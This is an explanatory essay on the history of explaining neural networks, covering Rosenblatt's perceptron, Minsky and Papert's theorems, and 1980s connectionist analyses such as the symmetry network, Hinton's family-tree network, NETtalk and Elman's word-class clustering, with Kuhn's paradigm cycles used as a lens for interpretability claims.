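# Cycles of explanation in neural network research and their lessons for interpretability claims

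## What does it mean to explain a neural network, and what is a paradigm cycle?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that pass numbers to each other. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, example by example, until the outputs are right, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Such networks underlie today's chatbots and image recognisers. Someone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and still not know why it gives the answers it does. Interpretability is the field that studies this problem, and its branch *mechanistic interpretability* looks for the internal mechanisms that produce a trained network's outputs.

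Researchers were trying to explain neural networks before the field had its current name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, counts studies from 1986 and 1991 as part of the field's history, and the wider history starts with the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Several times since then, researchers have announced a way to explain what networks do, claimed too much for it, and revised the claim. This history matters because AI safety motivates many of the current studies, according to the survey, and a safety argument (a structured case that an AI system is acceptably safe in a stated use) inherits the faults of any interpretability finding it relies on.

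### A network small enough to read

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activation. Input units take their activations from outside the network, output units give the result, and hidden units sit in between. Every connection between units has a weight, positive or negative. A receiving unit multiplies each sender's activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total *x* through a fixed function. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a large positive total into nearly 1 ("on") and a large negative total into nearly 0 ("off"). The activations of all the units in a layer, for one input, form a list called the activation vector. A list of two activations is a point on a plane, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies.

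*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the training method that most later work uses. The method measures the total error *E* as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, then works backwards through the layers to find how *E* would change with each weight *w*. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces *E*, using the rule Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step.

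One of their demonstrations is small enough to take apart completely. It has six input units in a row, each on or off, two hidden units and one output unit. The output should come on only when the input pattern is symmetrical, so that it reads the same from both ends. The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the weights from the inputs (here x₁ to x₆) to the hidden units (here A and B) were these:

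| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Hidden unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they are off by default. The output unit has a bias of 6.4, so it stays on unless input from the hidden units turns it off. Each hidden unit connects to it with a weight of −8.8.

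For the symmetrical pattern 100001, unit A receives 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, unit B also receives 0, and both stay off, so the output unit turns on. For 100000, A receives 14.2 and turns on, while B receives −14.2 and stays off. The output unit's total drops to about 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4, and it turns off. Rounded to whole numbers, the hidden layer's activation vector is (0, 0) for 100001 and (1, 0) for 100000.

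### What an explanation might offer

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) distinguish three ways to explain a neural network. One traces an output to parts of the input. "Semantic interpretation" identifies what the internal activity represents, and "algorithmic interpretation" identifies the procedure the network carries out. The symmetry network can be explained in all three ways, and each explains something quite different about it.

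Suppose someone wants to know which inputs matter to the network's output for 100000. Flipping x₁ or x₆ changes the output, because the pattern becomes symmetrical (000000 or 100001), while flipping any of the other four does not. By this test, x₁ and x₆ matter equally. But a method that multiplies each input's activation by its weight would give all the credit to x₁, since x₆ is off and contributes nothing to any sum. Two sensible definitions of "matters" therefore disagree even on a network with nine units. Averaging over all the patterns does not help, because 4 of the 32 patterns with x₁ on are symmetrical, and so are 4 of the 32 with x₁ off. No single input is evidence about symmetry by itself, which is why the task needs a hidden layer.

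The next step is to interpret the hidden units. Unit A comes on for 28 of the 56 asymmetrical patterns, and unit B comes on for the other 28. Calling A an "asymmetry detector" would therefore be wrong for half the cases, even though A is off for every symmetrical pattern. The weights, whose sizes are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, suggest a better label. Unit A is on when the left half of the pattern has a higher score than the right half, and unit B is on when the right half has the higher score. The left score is 4x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃, and the right score is its mirror image, 4x₆ − x₅ + 2x₄. No single hidden unit stands for "symmetrical", which corresponds to both units being off. This is a small example of the distinction between local and distributed representations, which recurs throughout the history. In a local representation, each item has its own unit, such as a "grandmother neuron" that fires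 only at the thought of one's grandmother. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items.

The eight patterns that can fill one half of the row get eight different scores, from −1 to 6, so the two scores are equal only if the halves mirror each other. The network in effect subtracts one score from the other. It needs two hidden units because each turns on only for a positive difference, and either one is enough to turn the output off. We can use this account to predict untested cases. If unit B is held at zero, the 28 patterns that used to turn it on should pass as symmetrical. Removing a unit this way is called ablation, and replacing an activation with the one from a different input is called patching. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organizes its history of the field around such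 interventions and calls the 1986 paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability.

In a longer 1985 report, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a different training run on the same task. The largest weights, about 12.5, were on the middle pair of inputs and the smallest, about 3.2, were on the outer pair. The ratio was again 4 : 2 : 1. The individual weights and the contribution of each input differed between the two runs, but the procedure was the same. They had not expected this solution and found it more elegant than any they had considered.

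In a sense, the table of weights was already a full explanation, since anyone can predict every output from it. Davies and Khakzar use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the representations and algorithm that achieve it, and the physical or software medium that runs it. They point out that without further interpretation, one can only name the activation vectors as the representations and the network's own arithmetic as the algorithm, which is correct but uninformative. A useful explanation is shorter than the arithmetic, uses terms a person understands, and still describes the network accurately. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as resting on the belief that such a description exists for trained networks in general, and treats formalizing the field's core assumptions as unfinished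 work.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component inside the network and sometimes for the property of the input that the component represents. They also doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. The symmetry network supports this doubt. We can describe A and B as two units that each compare the halves, or as a single signed difference that takes up two units because neither can go negative. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to do next.

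Anyone can check an explanation against every case when there are only 64 patterns. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, and its billions of weights are too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore have to pick something to study that they hope will explain the model, such as an input, a unit or a pattern of activity, and their choice has changed from one period to the next.

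### Explaining a network and explaining a mind

For much of the history of neural network research, people studied networks as a proposed explanation of human thought, rather than to explain what the networks themselves do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* defines connectionism as a movement in cognitive science that hopes to explain intellectual abilities using neural networks. *The New Associationism* (2026) quotes the leading connectionists of 1986, who hoped for "computationally sufficient and psychologically accurate mechanistic accounts of the phenomena of human cognition".

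Succeeding at one of these projects does not mean succeeding at the other. The account of the symmetry network above is about as complete as an explanation gets, but it does not explain how people notice that a face or a butterfly is symmetrical. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their training procedure, in its current form, was not a plausible model of learning in brains. The psychologist Michael McCloskey went further in his 1991 article *Networks and Theories*, arguing that connectionist networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of such theories, though they may help people develop them.

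The opposite case is a network that imitates people well while its own workings remain obscure. Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, outperformed every competing specialised model. Its makers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then softened that claim in the published version. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that it is a model of behaviour, not cognition. The dispute predates Centaur. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, holds that modern networks have fulfilled the promise of older ones by matching human performance on many tasks, but leaves open whether their mechanisms resemble ours.

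Earlier researchers often confused explaining a neural network with using one to explain the mind. A discovery about what hidden units had learned could be mistaken for evidence about the mind, and criticism of the network as a theory of the mind could seem to refute the discovery too. Any comparison with the present goes wrong if it repeats this confusion. Evidence that children do not learn the way a network does is an objection to the network as a model of human psychology, but a correct description of the network's weights remains correct. Similarly, the commercial success of neural networks since 2012 does not show that anyone in 1986 had explained one.

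### Kuhn's sequence

The idea that a field moves through cycles of confidence and collapse comes mostly from Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a young field has no paradigm, by which he meant a widely recognised achievement that for a time gives a community its model problems and solutions. Electrical research had no paradigm in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters started from attraction, others gave repulsion equal weight, and others thought of electricity as a fluid and started from conduction. Each group could explain its favourite effects but struggled with the rest. Benjamin Franklin's theory then explained nearly all of these effects, including the puzzling behaviour of the new Leyden jar, and the separate groups largely disappeared.

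In the normal science that follows, researchers take the paradigm for granted and use it to solve puzzles. When someone fails to solve one, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the theory. Kuhn called results that don't fit the paradigm anomalies, and he insisted that most of them do no harm. For sixty years, Newton's theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee (the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth). Physicists were right to wait, because the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. Occasionally an anomaly lasts so long, or concerns something so basic, that researchers lose confidence in the paradigm. In the resulting crisis, they propose many versions of the theory. By the early 1770s, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory of burning as there were chemists working on gases.

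A crisis can end when the old approach proves able to handle the problem after all, when scientists set the problem aside for a later generation, or when a new paradigm replaces the old one, which is the paradigm shift. Kuhn argued that scientists never drop a paradigm just because facts contradict it; they drop it when they have another to adopt. The new paradigm rebuilds the field "from new fundamentals" rather than extending the old one, with different methods and different ideas of what needs explaining.

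People in the field disagree about whether this sequence fits the history of explaining neural networks. Williams and colleagues report that others often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", while Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, applies Kuhn's phases to it. Unlike looser talk of "hype cycles", the sequence requires a shared achievement at the start and a successor that replaced its predecessor. If rival camps worked side by side without ever agreeing on fundamentals, the history looks more like that of electricity research before Franklin. It looks like ordinary accumulation if each period kept most of the last one's ideas and added some.

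Kuhn himself called his division between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic", and he left technology and money almost entirely out of his account. That omission could matter a good deal here. In the 1990s, researchers extracted readable rules from small trained networks. Mueller and colleagues report that the method declined as networks grew and the lists of rules became too long to read. The growth of networks was not an anomaly in Kuhn's sense.

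### The waves

"Wave" is a more neutral word than "paradigm" for a period in which one way of explaining networks dominated. The dates below are approximate, and work of each kind also took place outside them. A heat map marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that most affected the output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. A direction in activation space is a fixed weighted combination of units. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions. Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

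| Wave | Dates | Object taken as the unit of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | 1958 to about 1969 | The adjustable connection from a feature detector whose own inputs were fixed by hand |
| 1980s connectionism | About 1985 to the early 1990s | The pattern of activity over the hidden units |
| Heat maps, single neurons and probes | About 2012 to 2021 | The part of the input (heat maps), the individual unit (single neurons), or the property that a classifier can read from a layer (probes) |
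| Linear representation and superposition | About 2022 onwards | The direction in activation space |

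## What was claimed for and against the perceptron, and how was each claim revised?

Rosenblatt designed the perceptron as a theory of the brain. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) took what he called the "connectionist" position that the brain may never record images, and that what it learns takes the form of new pathways between stimuli and responses. Some of his contemporaries supposed instead that the brain stores coded images of what it has seen and compares new sights with them. Rosenblatt assumed that the brain's pathways start out largely random, and wanted to show that a randomly wired machine could still learn to recognise things.

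### The machine and its learning rule

A perceptron has three sets of units. The sensory units form a "retina" and come on when light reaches them. Each association unit has fixed connections from some of the sensory units, usually chosen at random, and comes on if its total input reaches a threshold. Each response unit takes a weighted sum of the association units' signals, with adjustable weights, and comes on if the sum reaches its own threshold. The Mark I, which Rosenblatt's group built in Buffalo in the late 1950s, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, reports in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that small motors adjusted the machine's weights and that it filled a room.

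In most versions of the 1958 theory, learning strengthened the active association units. The error-correcting rule came in 1960. After each example, the trainer compares the response unit's output *o* (1 for on, 0 for off) with the correct output *t*, and changes each weight by Δw = η(t − o)v, where *v* is the activation of the association unit that the weight connects to the response unit and η is the step size. A correct output leaves the weights unchanged. If the response unit was wrongly off, the weight of every active connection increases by η, and if it was wrongly on, the weight decreases by η.

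Rosenblatt's convergence theorem concerns this kind of procedure. If some setting of the weights classifies every stimulus correctly, and every stimulus keeps recurring, the procedure reaches a correct setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it starts from. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives a limit on that number, R²/γ², which Novikoff proved in 1962. Here *R* is the length of the longest input vector, and γ is the margin by which a correct solution separates the two classes. The proof sets a lower and an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, which starts at zero. Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the direction of the correct solution, so after *M* corrections the vector is at least *M*γ long. But a correction happens only when the current weights give the wrong answer, so each one adds at most R² to the square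 of the length, and the length is at most R√*M*. Both bounds can hold only if *M* is no more than R²/γ².

The convergence guarantee applies only if a correct setting exists, and the bound R²/γ² can be enormous. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) added that a machine with finitely many settings could also find a correct one by trying them all, so a guarantee of eventual success means little. They found geometric tasks on which learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

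### What Rosenblatt and the newspapers claimed

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The machine did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. After processing thirty to forty squares, the program correctly distinguished squares on the left of the field from those on the right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told the paper that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant speech translation was one difficult step beyond that.

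Olazaran explains that the program treated two images as similar if they covered the same part of the retina. It had not learned to recognise squares, and it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size scattered at random over the field.

Rosenblatt later compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained of a headline about a Frankenstein monster. The complaint was only partly fair, since he had made some of the predictions himself, and his 1958 paper, in a psychology journal, announced the "first actual completion" of a bridge between biophysics and psychology. He argued that six physical quantities, such as the number of connections per unit and the threshold, were enough to predict how a system would learn. He conceded that the bridge had yet to be proven in use. He also wrote that the perceptron could learn to give an object's colour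 if the object was on the left and its shape if it was on the right, but that the task "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard for it because the answer depends on a relation between two objects.

Rosenblatt was more careful in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), where he called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition", and by no means a complete one. He proved that for every way of sorting the patterns on a retina into two classes, some perceptron can do it. The proof gives each possible pattern its own association unit, an extreme form of local representation. Rosenblatt rightly called this solution uneconomical. A retina of 400 points would need 2⁴⁰⁰ units, a number with 121 digits. He also proved that as the number of stimuli grows, the share of possible classifications that a perceptron of fixed size can perform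 approaches zero.

His list of the machine's deficiencies included its size, its learning time, its dependence on a trainer, its poor generalisation and its inability to break a scene into parts. A perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of the retina would have to learn again for the lower half. He wrote that a large enough perceptron could in principle learn to reproduce every output of a digital computer without acquiring the computer's logic, and few later critics distinguished so plainly between matching behaviour and sharing a mechanism.

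### Exclusive-or

Rosenblatt left it as an exercise to show that a network with no association units, whose sensory units connect directly to the response unit, cannot perform every classification. The standard example of one it cannot perform is exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ turns on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least its threshold θ. The third column of the table lists the conditions the weights would have to satisfy.

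| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Correct output | Condition on a single unit | With a hidden unit: its state | With a hidden unit: total reaching the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | 0 < θ | off | 0 |
| 1, 0 | on | w₁ ≥ θ | off | 1 |
| 0, 1 | on | w₂ ≥ θ | off | 1 |
| 1, 1 | off | w₁ + w₂ < θ | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum is greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four.

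One hidden unit solves the problem. It has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5.

This network is a perceptron in Rosenblatt's sense, because its hidden unit is an association unit that takes input from two points. Each association unit in the Mark I could take input from up to 40. Rosenblatt's design could therefore always compute exclusive-or, although Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, an exhibit page about the 1969 book, still lists the inability to do so as a primary flaw that Minsky and Papert found in the perceptron.

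### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert's results concern larger problems. They treated each association unit as a yes-or-no test on the figure in the retina, and the response unit as a weighted vote among the tests. Without restrictions on the tests, there would be nothing to prove, because a single test could compute the answer. They therefore restricted each test to either a fixed number of points (the largest number used by any test is the perceptron's "order") or an area of fixed diameter.

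One of the problems was parity, or deciding whether an odd number of points are on. Exclusive-or is parity for two points. For a retina of *n* points, they proved that the order must be *n*, so at least one association unit must take input from the entire retina. To see why, suppose that tests of at most *k* points are enough. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so we can average the vote over every rearrangement of the retina and still get the right answers. The averaged vote is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of points that are on. As that number goes from 0 to *n*, the correct answer flips at every step, so the polynomial must cross the threshold *n* times, which requires a degree of at least *n*.

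The other was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. For tests of limited diameter, the proof needs just four long figures, which differ only at their ends. The original figure is in two pieces, so its vote must fall short of the threshold. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, so either change must raise the vote past the threshold. No single test covers both ends, so if both change, the two gains add up. The vote then passes the threshold even though the figure is again in two pieces. This is the exclusive-or argument on a larger scale. Limiting the number of points in each test instead of its diameter does not solve the problem, because on a 100-by-100 retina some tests would have to cover many hundreds of points.

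The same methods showed what perceptrons do well. A perceptron of order three can tell whether a figure is convex on a retina of any size, because it only has to check points three at a time, looking for a gap between two points of the figure.

Adding layers removes the obstacle to parity. Copies of the exclusive-or network can combine the Mark I's 400 points in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as in a knockout tournament. This takes nine rounds and 399 copies. The last unit gives the parity of the whole retina, and no unit has more than three incoming connections.

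Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion about such multilayer machines, their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. They also suspected that when a perceptron did succeed, a small part of it was usually responsible, rather than a "global, distributed activity". Rosenblatt had argued in 1958 that the perceptron's memory was distributed, so that losing some association units would slightly weaken all its memories without destroying any particular one. Ablation would have tested both views directly.

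Multilayer networks lacked a good training method. Rosenblatt had tried a "back-propagating" procedure that passed errors back to the association units and corrected their connections at random, with set probabilities. He proved that, with bounded weights, the procedure would almost certainly find a solution eventually if one existed. By Minsky and Papert's argument, this proof meant little, because blind search would eventually find a solution too. In simulations, Rosenblatt's procedure helped some small networks and made others unstable. An efficient method became widely known only in 1986, with backpropagation.

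### How a theorem became a verdict

Many people came to believe that the 1969 book had refuted neural networks altogether. In a later journal article, Olazaran calls this the official history. He argues that it took hold because symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit rules for manipulating symbols, had become established and its supporters needed to justify its position.

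His evidence is that researchers at the time read the same theorems in opposite ways, which sociologists call interpretative flexibility. In 1970 H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or easily tell which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Failing at these tasks was therefore arguably a success for a model of human perception. Block's reply was a good defense of the perceptron as a brain model, but it did not help anyone who had promised a machine that reads handwriting.

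Olazaran goes further and holds that in any controversy, the winner's technical superiority results from winning and never causes it. This claim fits the verdict on neural networks much better than it fits the proofs. Rosenblatt's side conceded that perceptrons were bad at parity and connectedness and disputed only how much that mattered.

The field was in trouble before the book appeared. In 1963 *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks because its editors found the field's progress "barely discernible". Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 people were getting worried, as researchers sought money for bigger machines that did not seem to be leading to progress. Motor-driven weights were too bulky for large networks, and nobody could train hidden layers well. After the decline, a Stanford group renamed its "adaptive linear neuron" an "adaptive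 linear element". It is hard to say how much each factor contributed to the decline, but the dates rule out the book as the only cause.

When neural networks came back in the 1980s, their supporters told the story differently. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) retells their version as a fairy tale. Two sisters, one building models from artificial neurons and the other from computer programs, compete for money from Lord DARPA, who stands for the Pentagon's research agency. The jealous programming sister sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival, Snow White. They return with a pig's heart, which stands for their theorems about one-layer networks.

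Papert admitted to "some hostility" in the work, and to wanting to stop funding and effort from going into what he still considered misguided applications. But he denied trying to kill the field. He said that more than half the book reports what perceptrons can do, and he blamed its reception on a culture in AI that wanted one universal mechanism and so judged every mechanism good or bad as a whole. This is a participant's defence, and it fits poorly with the book's introduction, which describes a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a holistic misconception. But he was right about how people had misread the mathematics. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, pairs the theorems with the false conclusions that people drew from them. For example, it pairs the result that perceptrons of limited order cannot detect connectedness with the conclusion that neural networks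 are useless for vision.

In 1958, Rosenblatt's admirers saw a program that could tell left from right and predicted machines that would read and translate. Readers of the 1969 book *Perceptrons* made much the same mistake when they applied its proofs about units that receive input from only part of a retina to networks of every kind. A demonstration is evidence only about the task and conditions tested, and an impossibility theorem applies only to the class of machines it defines. Extending either result requires an argument that the other cases are similar, which neither group had.

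Papert's own 1988 forecast had the same weakness. He noted that a new multilayer network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or, and that the connectionists had solved only toy problems and had not analyzed what would happen at realistic sizes. He was right about the missing analysis, but he also expected networks to scale very badly. Engineers have since trained language models with billions of weights using descendants of the 1986 training method.

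## How did connectionists of the 1980s explain what their networks had learned?

In most of Rosenblatt's perceptrons, the association units learned nothing, because their incoming connections never changed. Backpropagation adjusts those connections too, so from the mid-1980s a researcher could train a network to do a task well without knowing what its hidden units responded to. At first, researchers inspected the weights of single units by eye. Within a few years they were using statistics to analyze whole patterns of activity, partly because their own theory gave them reason to doubt that single units would be easy to interpret.

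### Labelling units by hand

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Each training case names a person and one of twelve relationships, such as Colin and "aunt", and the network has to turn on the output unit of everyone who fits, in this case Colin's two aunts. The trees supply 104 cases.

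The input layer has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship. The person units connect to one group of six hidden units, and the relationship units connect to another group of six. Both groups feed a layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six. That layer feeds 24 output units, one per person. The input code doesn't indicate that Colin is English, young, or related to anybody. The network has to learn any such information in training and represent it in the activations of six units.

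Hinton trained the network on 100 of the cases for 1,500 sweeps, after which every output unit that should have been on was above 0.8 and every other one was below 0.2. He then tested it on the remaining four cases, counting a unit as on if its output was above 0.5. The network got all four right after one training run and three right after another that started from different weights. Eight answers are a small test, but seven correct ones are very unlikely to be luck, because each required all 24 output units to be right.

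He then looked at the weights from the people to their six hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another separated the three generations, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third separated the branches of the family. Most units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian counterpart had very similar patterns, and the two trees could share most of the network.

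None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that each of the twelve relationships already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. He added that including a relationship like "spouse" would have favored encoding the person's sex as well. Retraining the network with such a relationship could have refuted this prediction, but he did not report trying it.

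These labels have an unusually firm basis. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so a hidden unit in this group receives only the weight from that unit plus its own bias. Its 24 weights therefore show how it responds to every possible input person, but not how later layers use that response. Hinton suggested that later units perform "micro-inferences", such as inferring that the answer is old if the person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age. But this was an illustration of what a unit could do, and he did not identify such a unit in the trained network.

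Patching would have tested the nationality label. If the label is right, a network asked for Colin's aunts with its nationality unit set to the Italian level should name the aunts of Alfonso, his Italian counterpart. Hinton reported no such experiment. The four held-back cases tested whether the network had learned the structure of the families, which it could have done whatever its individual units represented. Those cases do give the label some support, because in each one the network slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other tree, as one would expect if little besides the nationality unit distinguished the two families.

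Hinton also made the weights easier to read. After each weight change he shrank every weight by 0.2%, so only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This "weight decay" favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. It sometimes splits one job between two similar units, because two weights of *w*/2 have a sum of squares of *w*²/2 instead of *w*² for a single weight. Without weight decay, the network would have learned the training cases in 573 sweeps, but it is unknown how readable its units would have been.

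### Why a pattern might work better than a unit

The family-tree network uses a local code for its inputs and outputs and a distributed code in between. In *Distributed Representations*, published the same year, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued that a distributed code is often better, though they granted that local codes are easier to understand and build. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, only the connections of the chimpanzee unit change. With a distributed code, gorillas have a pattern similar to that of chimpanzees, so the same weight changes also make the network more likely to treat gorillas as liking onions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections mainly affect the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes associated with the part specific to chimpanzees.

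Local codes also have difficulty with new concepts, since each concept needs a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that a given unit connects to six particular others is about (1/100)⁶, or one in a trillion. The chance that any of the million does is therefore about one in a million. A distributed code can add a concept through small changes to many existing weights, without a spare unit.

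Their most surprising argument is that a code can become more precise when each of its units becomes less precise. Suppose 100 units have to record the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. A local code divides the square into a 10-by-10 grid and gives each cell a unit. As the dot moves from one side to the other, it passes through ten cells, so the network can distinguish ten positions. Suppose instead that each unit covers a circular zone of radius 0.1, with the centres scattered at random and the zones allowed to overlap. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. The dot's path cuts every zone whose centre lies within 0.1 of it, which is about 20 of the 100, and crosses each boundary twice, so the code changes about 40 times (ignoring the edges of the square). With a radius of 0.2, the path cuts about 40 zones and the code changes about 80 times.

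Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding. In general, the accuracy is proportional to *n r*^(*k*−1), where *n* is the number of units, *r* the radius and *k* the number of dimensions. For an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32.

The code cannot separate two dots that are close together, because they fall into many of the same zones. The zones should therefore be no wider than the usual distance between things that are present at once. Neighbouring positions also have similar codes, and so similar effects on the rest of the network, which is a drawback when they should have different effects.

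The same reasoning applies to things other than positions. A unit can stand for a set of items, and the network can identify an item as the only one that several sets share, much as generation, branch and nationality narrow down a person in the family trees. The sets that make a network efficient may not be ones people have a word for. Hinton and colleagues warned that even people who set every connection by hand may think they understand the network, but if its behavior depends on many overlapping influences, "this understanding can often be illusory."

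### Sorting NETtalk's patterns into groups

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, moved from examining single units to examining averages over a whole layer. Their network, NETtalk, receives seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. It has seven groups of 29 input units (203 in all), 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units represent features of speech sounds, such as voicing or vowel height, and the other five represent stress and syllable boundaries. Training adjusts 18,629 numbers.

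NETtalk got 95% of sounds correct after 50 passes through a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a first-grade child. It scored 78% on the child's next 439 words, which it had not been trained on. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the 1,000 most common English words, reached 98% on those words and 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. The training words made up a twentieth of the dictionary, and leaving them out would lower the score by about one point. A network with no hidden units reached 82% on the 1,000 common words, so much of English pronunciation can be learned without a hidden layer.

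Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network with 80 hidden units that had learned the common words to 95% accuracy. For any input, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities and had no clear label. They therefore listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as in "cat", and averaged the hidden layer's activation vector over every occurrence of each pairing. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. Hierarchical clustering then repeatedly joined the two closest points or groups until all the points were in one tree.

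The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowel pairings grouped mainly by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by similarity of sound. The analysis gave the same main branches for three networks with different starting weights, although their trained weights were completely different and no unit in one network seemed to do the same job as a unit in another. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the stable properties of a network belong to groups of units.

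That replication rules out an accident of one training run. But the three networks also shared the same text, input code and output code, which could produce some of the branches with little contribution from the hidden layer. The experimenters had given vowels their own output features, including high, medium and low, and consonants others, such as stop and nasal, so a network that produces the right outputs has to separate the two classes somewhere. The input code could explain the grouping of vowels by letter, because all the pronunciations of *a* share the same middle input unit, and even random weights would tend to give them similar hidden patterns. The grouping of consonants by sound is better evidence of learning, since the *c* of "cat" and the *k* of "kit" turn on different input units. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would have shown which groupings appeared without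 training, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported no such comparison.

They damaged the network by adding a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction to every weight, and its performance hardly changed. This supports the claim that no single connection is essential, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the distinction between vowels and consonants. To test that, they would have had to remove the difference between the two groups of patterns, or at least the unit that responded only to vowels, and see which sounds the network got wrong.

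### Word classes from word order

Clustering soon became a standard tool. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, applied it to a simple recurrent network, which copies its hidden activations into "context" units after each input and feeds them back in with the next one. The hidden activations therefore depend on both the current word and those before it. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate", and joined them into one stream of about 27,500 words. The network, with 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units, was trained to predict the next word. Each word had its own input unit, so the input code contained no information about grammar or meaning.

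No network could predict the next word in these sentences with certainty, so Elman compared his network's outputs with the actual frequencies of the words that could follow. After six passes through the training sentences, the average cosine between the two lists was 0.916, where 1 would mean the two were perfectly proportional. He measured this on those same sentences and reported no figure for new ones.

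Next, Elman averaged the hidden layer's activation vector over every occurrence of each word and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree had one branch for verbs and another for nouns. The verbs divided by whether they take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate things, with the animate ones dividing further into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones into breakable things and food. Elman wrote that the network had "discovered" these categories.

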